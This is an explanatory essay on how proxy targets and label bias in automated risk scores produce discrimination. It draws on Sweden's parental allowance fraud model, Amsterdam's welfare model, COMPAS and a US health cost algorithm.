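# Misspecified proxy targets and discrimination in automated judgements of people's behaviour

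## Targets, labels and scores: how a system comes to judge conduct

Governments, courts, employers and online platforms use automated systems to score people's behaviour, for example by estimating how likely a claimant is to have committed fraud, a defendant to reoffend, or a parent to neglect a child. Because records don't directly answer these questions, each system instead predicts something that was recorded, such as a mistake on a form or an arrest, and an official treats the prediction as a judgement of the person. This recorded substitute is called a proxy target. It can differ from what the institution wants to know, and if the difference is larger for some groups than for others, the score can discriminate even when the software works as designed. The practice is common. *Automating Suspicion* (Amnesty International, 2026) covers risk profiling in nine countries, including Australia,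 Chile, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists uses in criminal justice, health care, education, hiring, lending and child welfare.

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning risk profile until the summer of 2025 to check claims for temporary parental allowance, a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child, according to *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), a decision by the Swedish data protection authority, IMY. The system scored applicants and automatically sent those with the highest scores to a "control investigation", the kind the agency uses where it suspects intent. *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, by Lighthouse Reports, analysed the outcomes of 6,129 such checks from 2017. The data showed whether investigators had found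 a mistake in each application, but not whether the parent had meant to deceive anybody.

### From a claim to a flag

The agency wanted to stop incorrect payments and fraud. To identify fraud, it needed to know whether each parent intended to defraud. This intent is the target construct, written Y*. Databases don't record intent, so an institution has to choose a proxy target, written Y, that they do record. Here the proxy was "the application contained a mistake". Every past case then gets a label, which is the value of Y for that case, usually 1 or 0.

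How labels are produced gets less attention than it should. Amsterdam built a model to screen welfare applications and took its labels from past investigations, in which staff had marked each file as "investigation-worthy" or not. According to Lighthouse Reports, which examined the model with the city's cooperation, the city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. Past investigations are a lopsided sample because an institution has outcomes only for the people it chose to investigate, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels.

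Next come the features, written X: the facts about a person that go into the model. Amsterdam used 15. Training fits a formula that turns those features into a risk score, and the usual reading of the score is

score(X) ≈ P(Y = 1 | X),

the probability of the recorded outcome given the features. The formula contains Y and has no Y* in it. More data will not help with this. With a million extra cases the estimate would settle closer to the true probability of a recorded mistake, which is still not the probability of fraud.

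Finally, somebody sets a threshold, and people who score above it are flagged. In Amsterdam the threshold was 0.56. A flag there sent the file to investigators, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant to meetings and visit the home, but it did not automatically lead to rejection. Liu and colleagues argue that a prediction, the decision an official bases on it and the outcome for the person need to be studied together, since a model can predict well without improving outcomes. The decision is also where a wrongly chosen target causes harm, because an investigator opens a file on suspicion of intent when the score only estimates mistakes.

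The same substitution turns up wherever institutions score conduct:

| What the institution wants to know (Y*) | Usual stand-in (Y) | One way they come apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud | An incorrect form | Honest people misread the rules |
| Crime | An arrest | Many crimes lead to no arrest, and some arrests are false |
| Neglect of a child | Removal of the child from home | Removal depends on who gets reported and what officials decide |
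| Abusive speech | An annotator's toxicity label | Annotators disagree about what counts as abuse |
| Merit | Past hiring decisions | Earlier managers may have been prejudiced |

In the last four rows, the stand-in records what an official, an annotator or a manager did. The person being judged may have done nothing to produce it. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Solon Barocas, a researcher on computing and policy, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst (2015) described the hiring case to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. They explained that if an employer has consistently turned down applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions can learn to turn them down too. The model has only the old decisions to use as ground truth.

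Whether an imperfect proxy is unfair depends largely on whether its errors fall evenly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give the example of self-reported height on dating websites. Both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by more, so anyone who treats the errors as random noise will get the comparison between the sexes wrong. Label bias is error in a proxy target that differs systematically in this way between groups or kinds of case. The next section shows algebraically how it passes into a trained score.

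### Two different things called a proxy

Public debate about biased algorithms usually concerns another sort of proxy, the feature proxy. This is an input, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected trait. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) gives the invented example of a British school whose admissions model rejects nearly all foreign applicants. The school deletes nationality from the inputs, but the results stay the same because postcode is closely related to nationality.

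A proxy target is what the system predicts rather than one of its inputs, so deleting inputs leaves it in place. Barocas and Selbst treat "defining the problem" and "proxies" as separate problems, and one of their cases shows why. Evolv, a company that sold software for predicting which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It dropped that input because housing in the United States is racially segregated, so distance could stand in for race. But if an employer treats a low risk of quitting as the mark of a good worker, the target counts against anyone who leaves to care for a relative, however good their work was, and removing inputs does not change that.

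A feature proxy can do harm even in a model that accurately predicts what the employer wants to predict, which is why Barocas and Selbst class such models as "too good". A model with a bad proxy target may accurately predict something else. The two faults often occur together. If past labels were harsher on one group, the model can reproduce that harshness only through an input that tracks the group, such as a postcode. Removing feature proxies can therefore reduce the effect of label bias, but it cannot make a model that predicts mistakes predict fraud instead.

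Amsterdam's record suggests that problems with a target are easy to overlook. In a handbook for its developers, the city warned about "construct validity bias", gave fraudulent behaviour as an example of something that can't be observed directly, and advised combining several measures to form a target. Later in the handbook, using a fraud model as an example, it told them that the labels in most datasets can be trusted. About a year later, the city piloted its welfare model with the label it had admitted was subjective.

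### Counting the errors

Auditors check a score with a confusion matrix, which sorts people into four cells by whether the system flagged them and whether they have the recorded outcome. True positives were flagged and have the outcome, while false positives were flagged but do not have it. False negatives have the outcome but were not flagged, and true negatives were not flagged and do not have it. The invented figures below are for two groups of 1,000 claimants each, with "a mistake on the form" as the outcome.

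| | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positives (TP) | count | 100 | 30 |
| False positives (FP) | count | 100 | 45 |
| False negatives (FN) | count | 100 | 70 |
| True negatives (TN) | count | 700 | 855 |
| Flagging rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 20% | 7.5% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 50% | 60% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 10% | 4.5% |
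| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 12.5% | 5% |

The last three rows all concern the same false positives, divided by different totals. An investigator with a pile of flagged files cares about the false discovery rate: how many of these people made no mistake? A claimant who filled in the form correctly cares about the false positive rate, the chance of a flag despite having done so. The false positive share is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group, careful or careless, ends up wrongly flagged. (Names vary, and not always harmlessly. Amsterdam's handbook gives the formula for the flagging rate under the name "positive predictive value", which statisticians use for the share of flagged people who do have the outcome.)

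Group A gets the worse treatment by every rate except the false discovery rate, which is worse for Group B. Real systems show the same split. In the first version of Amsterdam's model, Lighthouse Reports found a false discovery rate of 39.6 percent for Dutch applicants and 33.3 percent for non-Dutch applicants, but a false positive rate of 25.9 percent for Dutch applicants and 43.9 percent for non-Dutch applicants. When the outcome is more common in one group than another, an imperfect score generally cannot equalise all these measures at once.

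The matrix is hard to fill in because investigators normally check only the people a system flags. They can count true and false positives, but without a random sample they can only guess at the true and false negatives. In the Swedish data, 1,047 of the 6,129 investigations were of applicants chosen at random, and the model had picked the other 5,082. Lighthouse Reports used the random group to estimate how many of some 977,730 applicants had made mistakes, then subtracted the true positives to estimate the false negatives. The newsroom had to assume that the agency ran the model on every applicant.

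Even a complete matrix counts errors against Y, the recorded outcome. If a full inquiry into the cases in the invented table found intent to defraud in 10 of Group A's 100 true positives and 10 of Group B's 30, then 190 of the 200 people flagged in Group A (95 percent) and 65 of the 75 flagged in Group B (87 percent) would have done nothing fraudulent. Group A, which looked better off by the false discovery rate, would now be worse off, and an auditor with only the recorded outcomes could not have known. Critics of these systems also confuse Y with wrongdoing. Lighthouse Reports describes a true positive as someone correctly predicted "to have done something wrong", but in Amsterdam it meant that a human reviewer agreed the file deserved a closer look.

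### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone automated such judgements. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what test publishers should have to prove. Two of its members wrote up the hardest part in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In their example, test scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough evidence if the tester claims only to predict sweating. A claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. The tester can rule that out by showing that scores agree with other signs of anxiety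 and are unrelated to things like vocational aims that would point to ambition.

The statement that a risk score measures the risk of fraud needs much more support than the statement that it predicts which claims contain a mistake. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure.

Cronbach and Meehl also saw that the criterion used to check a test may be no better than the test itself. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and ask why that rating should count as the truth when judging a test. They allow, though, that a measure can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to check it. People first judged heat by touch and accepted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with them; now we trust the thermometer over touch. A model trained on caseworkers'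 labels might similarly improve on their judgement by averaging out their random errors. But people had independent evidence for trusting the thermometer, such as the steady melting points of materials. A fraud score that its owners test only against more recorded mistakes lacks such evidence.

In management theory, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an updated reprint of a 1975 essay, starts from the observation that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s while writing on monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Both describe behaviour changing in response to a measure, so neither quite fits the Swedish case. Parents there did not know that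 an algorithm had flagged them (Lighthouse Reports, 2024), so they could hardly have gamed it, and the gap between a mistake and a fraud existed before the system scored anyone.

Training fits a model to the label and to nothing else. When the label omits part of what the designers meant, researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, call the fault a misspecified objective. The system optimises the goal as written, and the omitted part has no effect on the result.

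*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), a law review article previewed in their testimony, brought the idea into discrimination law. Jacobs and Wallach then brought the psychologists' tests into computer science. They argue that many of the known harms of automated scoring come from a mismatch between a construct and its measurement, and that computer scientists miss this mismatch because they mostly check whether a model predicts held-out data. A model that predicts arrests well counts as a good model under that check.

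Jacobs and Wallach begin with reliability, which means that the same person gets the same result twice. Britain's Universal Credit benefit failed this test because it added up wages over a monthly window that began when the claimant applied. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, while an identical worker with a different start date would not. Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects. One of them, discriminant validity, requires that a score not reflect things like race or poverty beyond any real connection they have with the construct. Another, content validity, requires that the measure cover what the construct means. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years", which includes false arrests and omits every crime the police never solved.

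*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other systems' output. The framework's test of convergent validity, which checks whether a score agrees with other measures of the same thing, can mislead if used carelessly. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS would probably pass, since its scores would correlate with those of other tools that also rely on arrests.

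## How an error in the target becomes unequal treatment

Suppose an institution has unlimited data and a model that fits it perfectly. For a person with features x who belongs to group g, the score then equals the average recorded outcome among all such people, and that average has two parts:

E[Y | x, g] = E[Y* | x, g] + d(x, g).

E[Y* | x, g] is the average of what the institution wants to know, such as the share of these people who committed fraud, and d is the error from recording Y instead of Y*. The equation is true by definition, so it is not evidence about any particular system. But it does imply that if two people are equally likely to have committed fraud, any difference between their scores is a difference in d.

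Many errors in the target still leave people ranked correctly. Suppose every fraudster hands in an incorrect form, and so does a fraction a of honest people. Someone whose true chance of fraud is p then gets a score of p + a(1 − p), which is too high by d = a(1 − p). If a is the same for everybody, the scores overstate fraud and investigators waste time on honest people, but two people with the same p still get the same score, and a higher p still means a higher score. If a is larger in one group, members of that group score higher than other people with the same p.

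Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) rank purely random error as the least threatening kind in *Ground(less) Truth*, a framework for studying proxy targets, because a model can still learn an unbiased estimate of the true outcome from noisy labels. Collecting more cases helps with this noise. But *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) shows, for the simple case of linear regression, that error that depends on the features leaves the estimates wrong however large the sample.

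### A predictor that makes no mistakes

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 benefit claimants, 1,000 are native speakers of the language on the form and 1,000 learned it as adults. Fifty people in each group are committing fraud, and all of them have submitted an incorrect form. Another 100 native speakers and 200 later learners have made honest mistakes on theirs. A model predicts which forms are incorrect without a single error.

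| | Native speakers | Later learners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudsters | 50 | 50 |
| Honest people with an incorrect form | 100 | 200 |
| People flagged | 150 | 250 |
| False positive rate, counted against the form | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate, counted against fraud | 100 / 950 = 10.5% | 200 / 950 = 21.1% |
| False discovery rate, counted against fraud | 100 / 150 = 67% | 200 / 250 = 80% |

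The two groups contain the same number of fraudsters, yet an honest later learner is twice as likely to be flagged as an honest native speaker. Moving the threshold won't help, because all 400 flagged people have the same score, 1. If investigators have time for only 200 of them and choose them at random, they will still investigate about 50 honest native speakers and 100 honest later learners.

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. If the 300 honest mistakes had been split evenly, 150 in each group, the model would still have flagged 300 honest people, but the rate would have been 15.8 percent in both groups.

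This model would pass any audit that counts errors against the form. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes the same problem in hiring, where a model trained on performance reviews can appear to satisfy a fairness metric only because the metric has inherited the bias in the reviews. One defence is to assume that the model predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what is still wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues devised this thought experiment, called the Oracle Test, for child-welfare tools, and Guerdan and colleagues recommend it more widely.

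### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Researchers can rarely measure d in a real system, because that requires records of Y*. The best-measured exception concerns medical need, not conduct. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial product that American health systems use to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools like this score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers obtained the scores, inputs and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, for 2013 to 2015.

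The programme is for people with the greatest health needs. The algorithm uses the previous year's insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care will cost in the coming year, and it has no input for race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for enrolment. It referred others above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

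The algorithm was nearly even-handed in predicting its target, cost. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. That count includes only conditions doctors had diagnosed, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

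Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which explains the disparity. This gap is close to a direct measurement of how d differs between the two groups. All of these patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, as well as patients' mistrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices. Their data do not show how much each contributes. Because a high score here brings help, people lose out when the proxy understates their need, whereas in fraud detection they lose out when it overstates their guilt.

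The most quoted number from the study is that fixing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This number comes from a simulation, not from retraining the algorithm on health. The researchers swapped the White patient just above the 97th percentile with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation uses the conditions that patients turned out to have, which are not available when a model makes its predictions, and it only replaces White patients with Black ones. The result therefore measures the size of the disparity but is a poor forecast of what a new target would achieve.

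The researchers trained three models of their own that differed only in the target, then looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Target | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
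| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Someone comparing the three models on predictive performance might have chosen any of them, but the Black share nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The summary that *Science* printed with the paper overstates this result in saying that reformulating the algorithm "eliminates the racial bias".

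Doctors did not correct this disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Obermeyer and colleagues describe this as a small correction, but they report a P value of 0.83 for the difference, so there may have been no correction. If the patients with the worst predicted health in each band had been chosen, 26.9 percent of those enrolled would have been Black.

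There were sensible reasons to predict cost. The programme is partly meant to save money, insurers hold good data on spending, and the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to grade the ten most widely used algorithms. Practical considerations like these are normal. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care and found that they weigh validity against simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources a target requires. Some switched targets when the original proved hard to predict. Choosing a target for its predictability is risky, though, because a biased target can be easy to predict if its bias correlates with the model's input features.

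### How the error reaches a model without data on the group

The hospital's algorithm had no data on race and still passed the gap on. To see how, average the opening equation over the groups:

E[Y | x] = E[Y* | x] + Σ P(g | x) d(x, g),

where P(g | x) is the probability that a person with features x belongs to group g. If the features say nothing about the group, everyone carries the same blend of the groups' errors. If they give the group away, each person carries the error of their own group, just as if the model had an input for it.

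In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) proved that when label errors depend only on the group, the bias a model inherits from its labels is the product of two quantities. The first is the difference in average error between the groups. The second is how much the probability of belonging to one group, as estimated from the model's inputs, changes when an applicant's materials are rewritten to suggest the other group.

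They tested it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. The researchers then corrupted the training labels by adding b points on average for men and subtracting b points for women. The model's inputs were mostly text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a document's content. The inputs had no field for gender, but a separate model could predict it from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6 percent. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other, so random guessing scores 50 percent. Changing names, pronouns and similar cues to make a female applicant appear male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 0.91.

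The formula therefore predicts an inherited bias of 2b × 0.91 points, added to any bias the model already had. At b = 2.5 this is about 4.6 points, and in the experiment almost no women remained in the top fifth of applicants. With the cues removed, a model could still predict gender from the neutral versions with an AUC of 81.3 percent.

Even with uncorrupted labels, the model marked men down by 0.64 points, give or take 0.56. Isley and colleagues attribute this to missing information. When a model lacks relevant information that differs between men and women, it can use signs of gender as a substitute. They suggest that this may also explain why a well-known Amazon hiring tool penalised CVs containing the word "women's", which most people blame on biased hiring records. An unfair score therefore doesn't prove that the labels were biased, and the two causes can be hard to tell apart from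 outside.

Their test used one programme and an invented bias. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, ran a broader one on seven datasets that fairness researchers often use. They took cases from the disadvantaged group that had a favourable label, such as an income above $50,000, and flipped some of those labels to unfavourable. They trained models on the altered data and tested them on unaltered data. They then measured the gap in true positive rates, which is how much more often the model correctly predicted the favourable outcome for people who had it in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group.

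| Dataset and trait | AUC for predicting the trait from the other features | Gap with no labels flipped | Gap with 20% flipped | Gap with all flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Community crime rates, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
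| Skin images, skin colour | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS defendants, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The four datasets with the strongest feature proxies ended up with the four widest gaps. In the COMPAS and employment data, where the other features reveal little about race, even flipping every favourable label produced no statistically significant change. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing features one by one from the income and employment data, flipped labels had less effect on the gap. The effect shrank much more for income, which initially had stronger feature proxies.

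The bad labels did damage even where the gap was narrow. In the datasets with weak feature proxies, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell as well, because the models could not separate the groups and the error affected everyone.

The same experiments cast doubt on the popular remedy of collecting more data on disadvantaged groups, which may not help them if the data include biased judgements of them. Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data changed the gap significantly in only three of the eight comparisons, and in one of those it made the gap smaller. When a fifth of the favourable labels were flipped, in six of the eight comparisons the gap was narrower with the group left out than with it included, but the difference exceeded its standard deviation only for marital status.

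Real label bias is more complicated than random flipping, and the "unaltered" test data still contain any bias they started with. In COMPAS, for example, the outcome is itself an arrest record. The results are evidence of how models transmit a known error, but they don't measure how large the error is in practice. For image segmentation, the task of marking out regions of a picture, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) adds that biased labels make subgroups easier to separate, which may make it easier for a model to learn the bias.

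### When more information makes a score worse

Removing features goes against the usual advice, which is to give a model everything available and let training ignore what is useless. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that this advice can fail when the target is a proxy. Compare a simple model, which predicts Y from features X, with a complex model, which also has the feature Z. Both aim at the proxy Y, but the theorem concerns their mean squared errors when judged against the true outcome Y*:

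error of complex model − error of simple model = G − 2C.

G is the amount by which Z improves prediction of the proxy, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the complex model's score and the true outcome among people with the same X. If the proxy and the true outcome are identical, C equals G, and the complex model predicts better by G. In a supplement to the paper, Zanger-Tishler and the same co-authors show that extra features also do no harm when the two outcomes differ only by independent random noise. But if C is less than half of G, the complex model is worse at predicting the true outcome, and if C is zero or negative, it is worse by at least G. A developer who tests only against recorded outcomes can calculate G but not C.

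A single feature Z that enters the model linearly should be left out if, among people who are alike on the other features, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the opposite direction.

Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to be arrested three times there, so that person has probably offended less. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person will probably also offend less in future, but is more likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrests will therefore raise their score because of the neighbourhood, although their lower risk of offending should reduce it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built an artificial population along these lines. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour and the other links in the model are set to 0.4, their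 formulas give, for people with the same arrest record, a covariance of +0.31 between heavy policing and future arrests and of −0.06 between heavy policing and future offending.

They then used data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The rearrests in this dataset are real, but nobody has a record of who reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending. They gave each person a probability of reoffending based on age, past arrests and a number ρ, which sets how living with heavy policing relates to offending among people with the same age and past arrests. Their measure of heavy policing was whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The simple model used age and past arrests, and the complex one also used the district. The simple model predicted the simulated offending better when ρ was negative, and the complex one did when ρ was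 positive and large enough.

The theorem therefore does not settle whether a court's risk score should include location, because that depends on the sign and size of ρ, neither of which can be determined from arrest data. It does show that comparing how well the models predict rearrest cannot settle the question, because the complex model will normally predict rearrest better whatever ρ is.

Medical data allow a fuller test because they include a measure of the true outcome. Using the public version of the hospital data, synthetic but built to resemble the original, the researchers trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, while the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black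 patients. This improvement did not require changing the biased target, although switching to a better target remains the more direct repair.

### Five ways a recorded outcome can mislead

The argument so far assumes that the institution can at least learn E[Y | x, g] for everyone it will score, but often it can't, because its earlier decisions shaped the records. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues describe five sources of what they call target variable bias.

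Outcome measurement error is the gap between Y and Y* that d describes. It can arise in any scoring task, even one where the decision doesn't affect the outcome, such as labelling a comment as toxic. The remaining sources appear only when past decisions affected what happened next or what was recorded.

Intervention effects occur when a decision changes the outcome. A child-welfare agency may want to know how much danger a child would be in without help, but many of the families in its files received help. If the help worked, those families look safe in the files. A model trained on the files will then underestimate the risk for the people who benefit most from intervention.

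Courts have the same problem of selective labels as Amsterdam's welfare files. They can observe whether a defendant released on bail is rearrested, but not what a detained defendant would have done. Selection bias makes this worse, because judges and caseworkers don't choose people at random, so some groups are over-represented among the people with known outcomes and others are nearly absent. Models that predict rearrest perform worse for groups that judges previously denied bail.

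Finally, confounding arises when something outside the data influences both the decision and the outcome. A social worker may hear fear in a caller's voice, send an investigator because of it, and be right to do so. The database records the investigation and its result, but not the fear in the caller's voice. Standard statistical corrections for selective labels and intervention effects compare similar cases that received different decisions, so they cannot fully succeed when the cases differ in ways that nobody recorded.

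These sources can occur together. If a welfare office investigates mostly immigrants and records mistakes as fraud, the label's errors differ by group, and most of the people the office never suspected have no label at all. Research on how people use such predictions has largely ignored the issue. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on human decisions with algorithmic advice and found that 66 assumed that the proxy and the true target were the same, that people and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. Only one of the other six examined measurement error in the target.

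## Mistakes counted as fraud in welfare risk scores

Fraud requires intent, but a welfare agency's files mostly record whether a caseworker found something wrong with a claim. Data on Sweden's parental allowance model are useful for studying what happens when an agency treats a mistake as a sign of fraud, because they include applicants whom the agency checked at random.

Lighthouse Reports obtained those data from the ISF, which supervises the Social Insurance Agency. The ISF had used them for a 2018 analysis and reported that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency disputed the analysis and later refused requests from Lighthouse Reports for three years, arguing that the information would help fraudsters. The newsroom then asked the ISF, which provided the dataset.

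### Who the Swedish model picked

Among the 1,047 applicants whom the agency chose at random, women made no more mistakes than men. A random group gives the rate of mistakes before any model or caseworker has decided whom to suspect. About two thirds of the 5,082 people the model picked in 2017 were women, and women accounted for a similar share of the mistakes investigators found in that group. An analyst who had only those 5,082 cases could easily conclude, wrongly, that women make more mistakes.

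Lighthouse Reports compared the groups on several measures. Each figure below is the first group's rate divided by the second group's. Precision is the share of flagged people who had made a mistake, which equals one minus the false discovery rate.

| Groups compared | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | about 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
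| No degree / degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below / above the median | about 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

These ratios apply to a low base rate. The model picked about one applicant in 190, so most people in every group never heard from an investigator.

Women did worse than men on all three measures. For the other groups, the gaps in the last column are reversed and much smaller. An official could argue that the model was, if anything, lenient towards people with a foreign background, correctly noting that investigators who checked them found mistakes more often. A parent with a foreign background who had made no mistakes could reply, also correctly, that they were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as a Swedish-background parent with a faultless application.

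But neither argument is about fraud. If people who struggle with Swedish forms make more honest mistakes, a model that predicts mistakes will look more precise for them, because honest mistakes count as hits. The data are not enough to show whether this happened. They are also broken down by only one trait at a time, so nobody can check how the model treated, for example, women with a foreign background. The agency never released the model's inputs, so the cause of the disparities remains unknown. Biased labels or missing information could have produced them.

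### Two wrong days

The agency estimates that it wrongly pays out SEK 1.3 billion (€113 million) a year in temporary parental allowance, and it attributes SEK 800 million of that to parents who cheat on purpose. Caseworkers reviewed a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 percent of them. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, although nobody had established that the parents meant to cheat.

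Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications, or about 5 percent of all applications, count as fraudulent. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a four-day rule would lower the share to just over 6 percent of the faulty applications, or a little over 1 percent of all applications. The choice of cutoff therefore changes the number of supposed fraudsters about fourfold. The agency refused to justify the cutoff, again saying that an explanation would help people who want to cheat.

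A parent who enters the wrong dates for a two-day absence can end up with two wrong days. A rule that only counts days cannot distinguish that parent from one who is cheating, although longer errors may be more suspicious.

The agency has staff who investigate intent. In 2022 they investigated 5,520 cases in which the agency already suspected fraud in this benefit, and referred 1,686 of them (30.5 percent) to the police. The following year prosecutors reported the outcome of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains, together 24 percent. The two sets of figures are not for the same group of people, and prosecutors may drop a case against a guilty parent for lack of proof, so the low conviction rate does not show that the other parents were honest.

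According to Lighthouse Reports, the estimate also helped the agency obtain money and new legal powers, and it was one of the main justifications for keeping the models secret.

### A fairness test that the model could hardly fail

After rejecting its supervisor's analysis, the agency designed its own fairness test. The test first compares each group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model picked. A group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. If a group passes, the agency does no further fairness checks for it.

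If a group fails, the agency also compares the group's share of the people the model picked with its share of the picked people who had made mistakes. If the two shares differ by more than 10 percentage points, lawyers at the agency examine the results and decide whether the agency can still use the model.

When Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the test, only people with higher education failed the first comparison, because their share had halved. This meant the test flagged a group that the model favoured. Every group passed the second comparison, so the agency would have had no reason to adjust anything.

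Women made up 56 percent of the random sample, so their share could not double. The test would therefore flag the over-selection of women only if the men's share fell by half, from 44 to 22 percent. By then the model would be picking about three and a half women for every man, and a woman would be 2.8 times as likely as a man to be picked. The actual ratio was just over 1.5, which raised the women's share from 56 to about 66 percent, well inside the limit.

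The second comparison is just as loose, because a group's share of the flags and its share of the mistakes found will be close unless investigators find mistakes at very different rates in different groups. In the 2017 figures, the two shares differ by about 2 percentage points for women. For the difference to reach 10 points, flagged men would have to be about one and a half times as likely as flagged women to have made a mistake.

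Neither comparison uses the most informative part of the random sample, which is how often each group makes mistakes when people aren't selected on suspicion. The ISF did use this information, and the model failed its test, which compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes the model had found.

### How the Swedish model ended

The agency did not dispute the newsroom's analysis. It argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often does them no harm, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that the agency delays payments while it investigates, and that some parents could not cover basic essentials in the meantime. When reporters asked why the agency had an equal treatment test for something it did not regard as a disadvantage, it said only that a test was "appropriate".

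The agency's better defence was that the models are more accurate than random selection. If so, the agency can find the same number of mistakes while checking fewer people, which benefits honest applicants as a whole. That doesn't justify the uneven spread of the remaining checks, or sending people with a high risk of a mistake to fraud investigators.

The agency itself conflates fraud and error when describing its models. In a May 2025 report to the government, it called risk profiles an effective tool for preventing benefit crime, and in the same paragraph said it uses them to identify cases with a possibly higher risk of error (Försäkringskassan, 2025).

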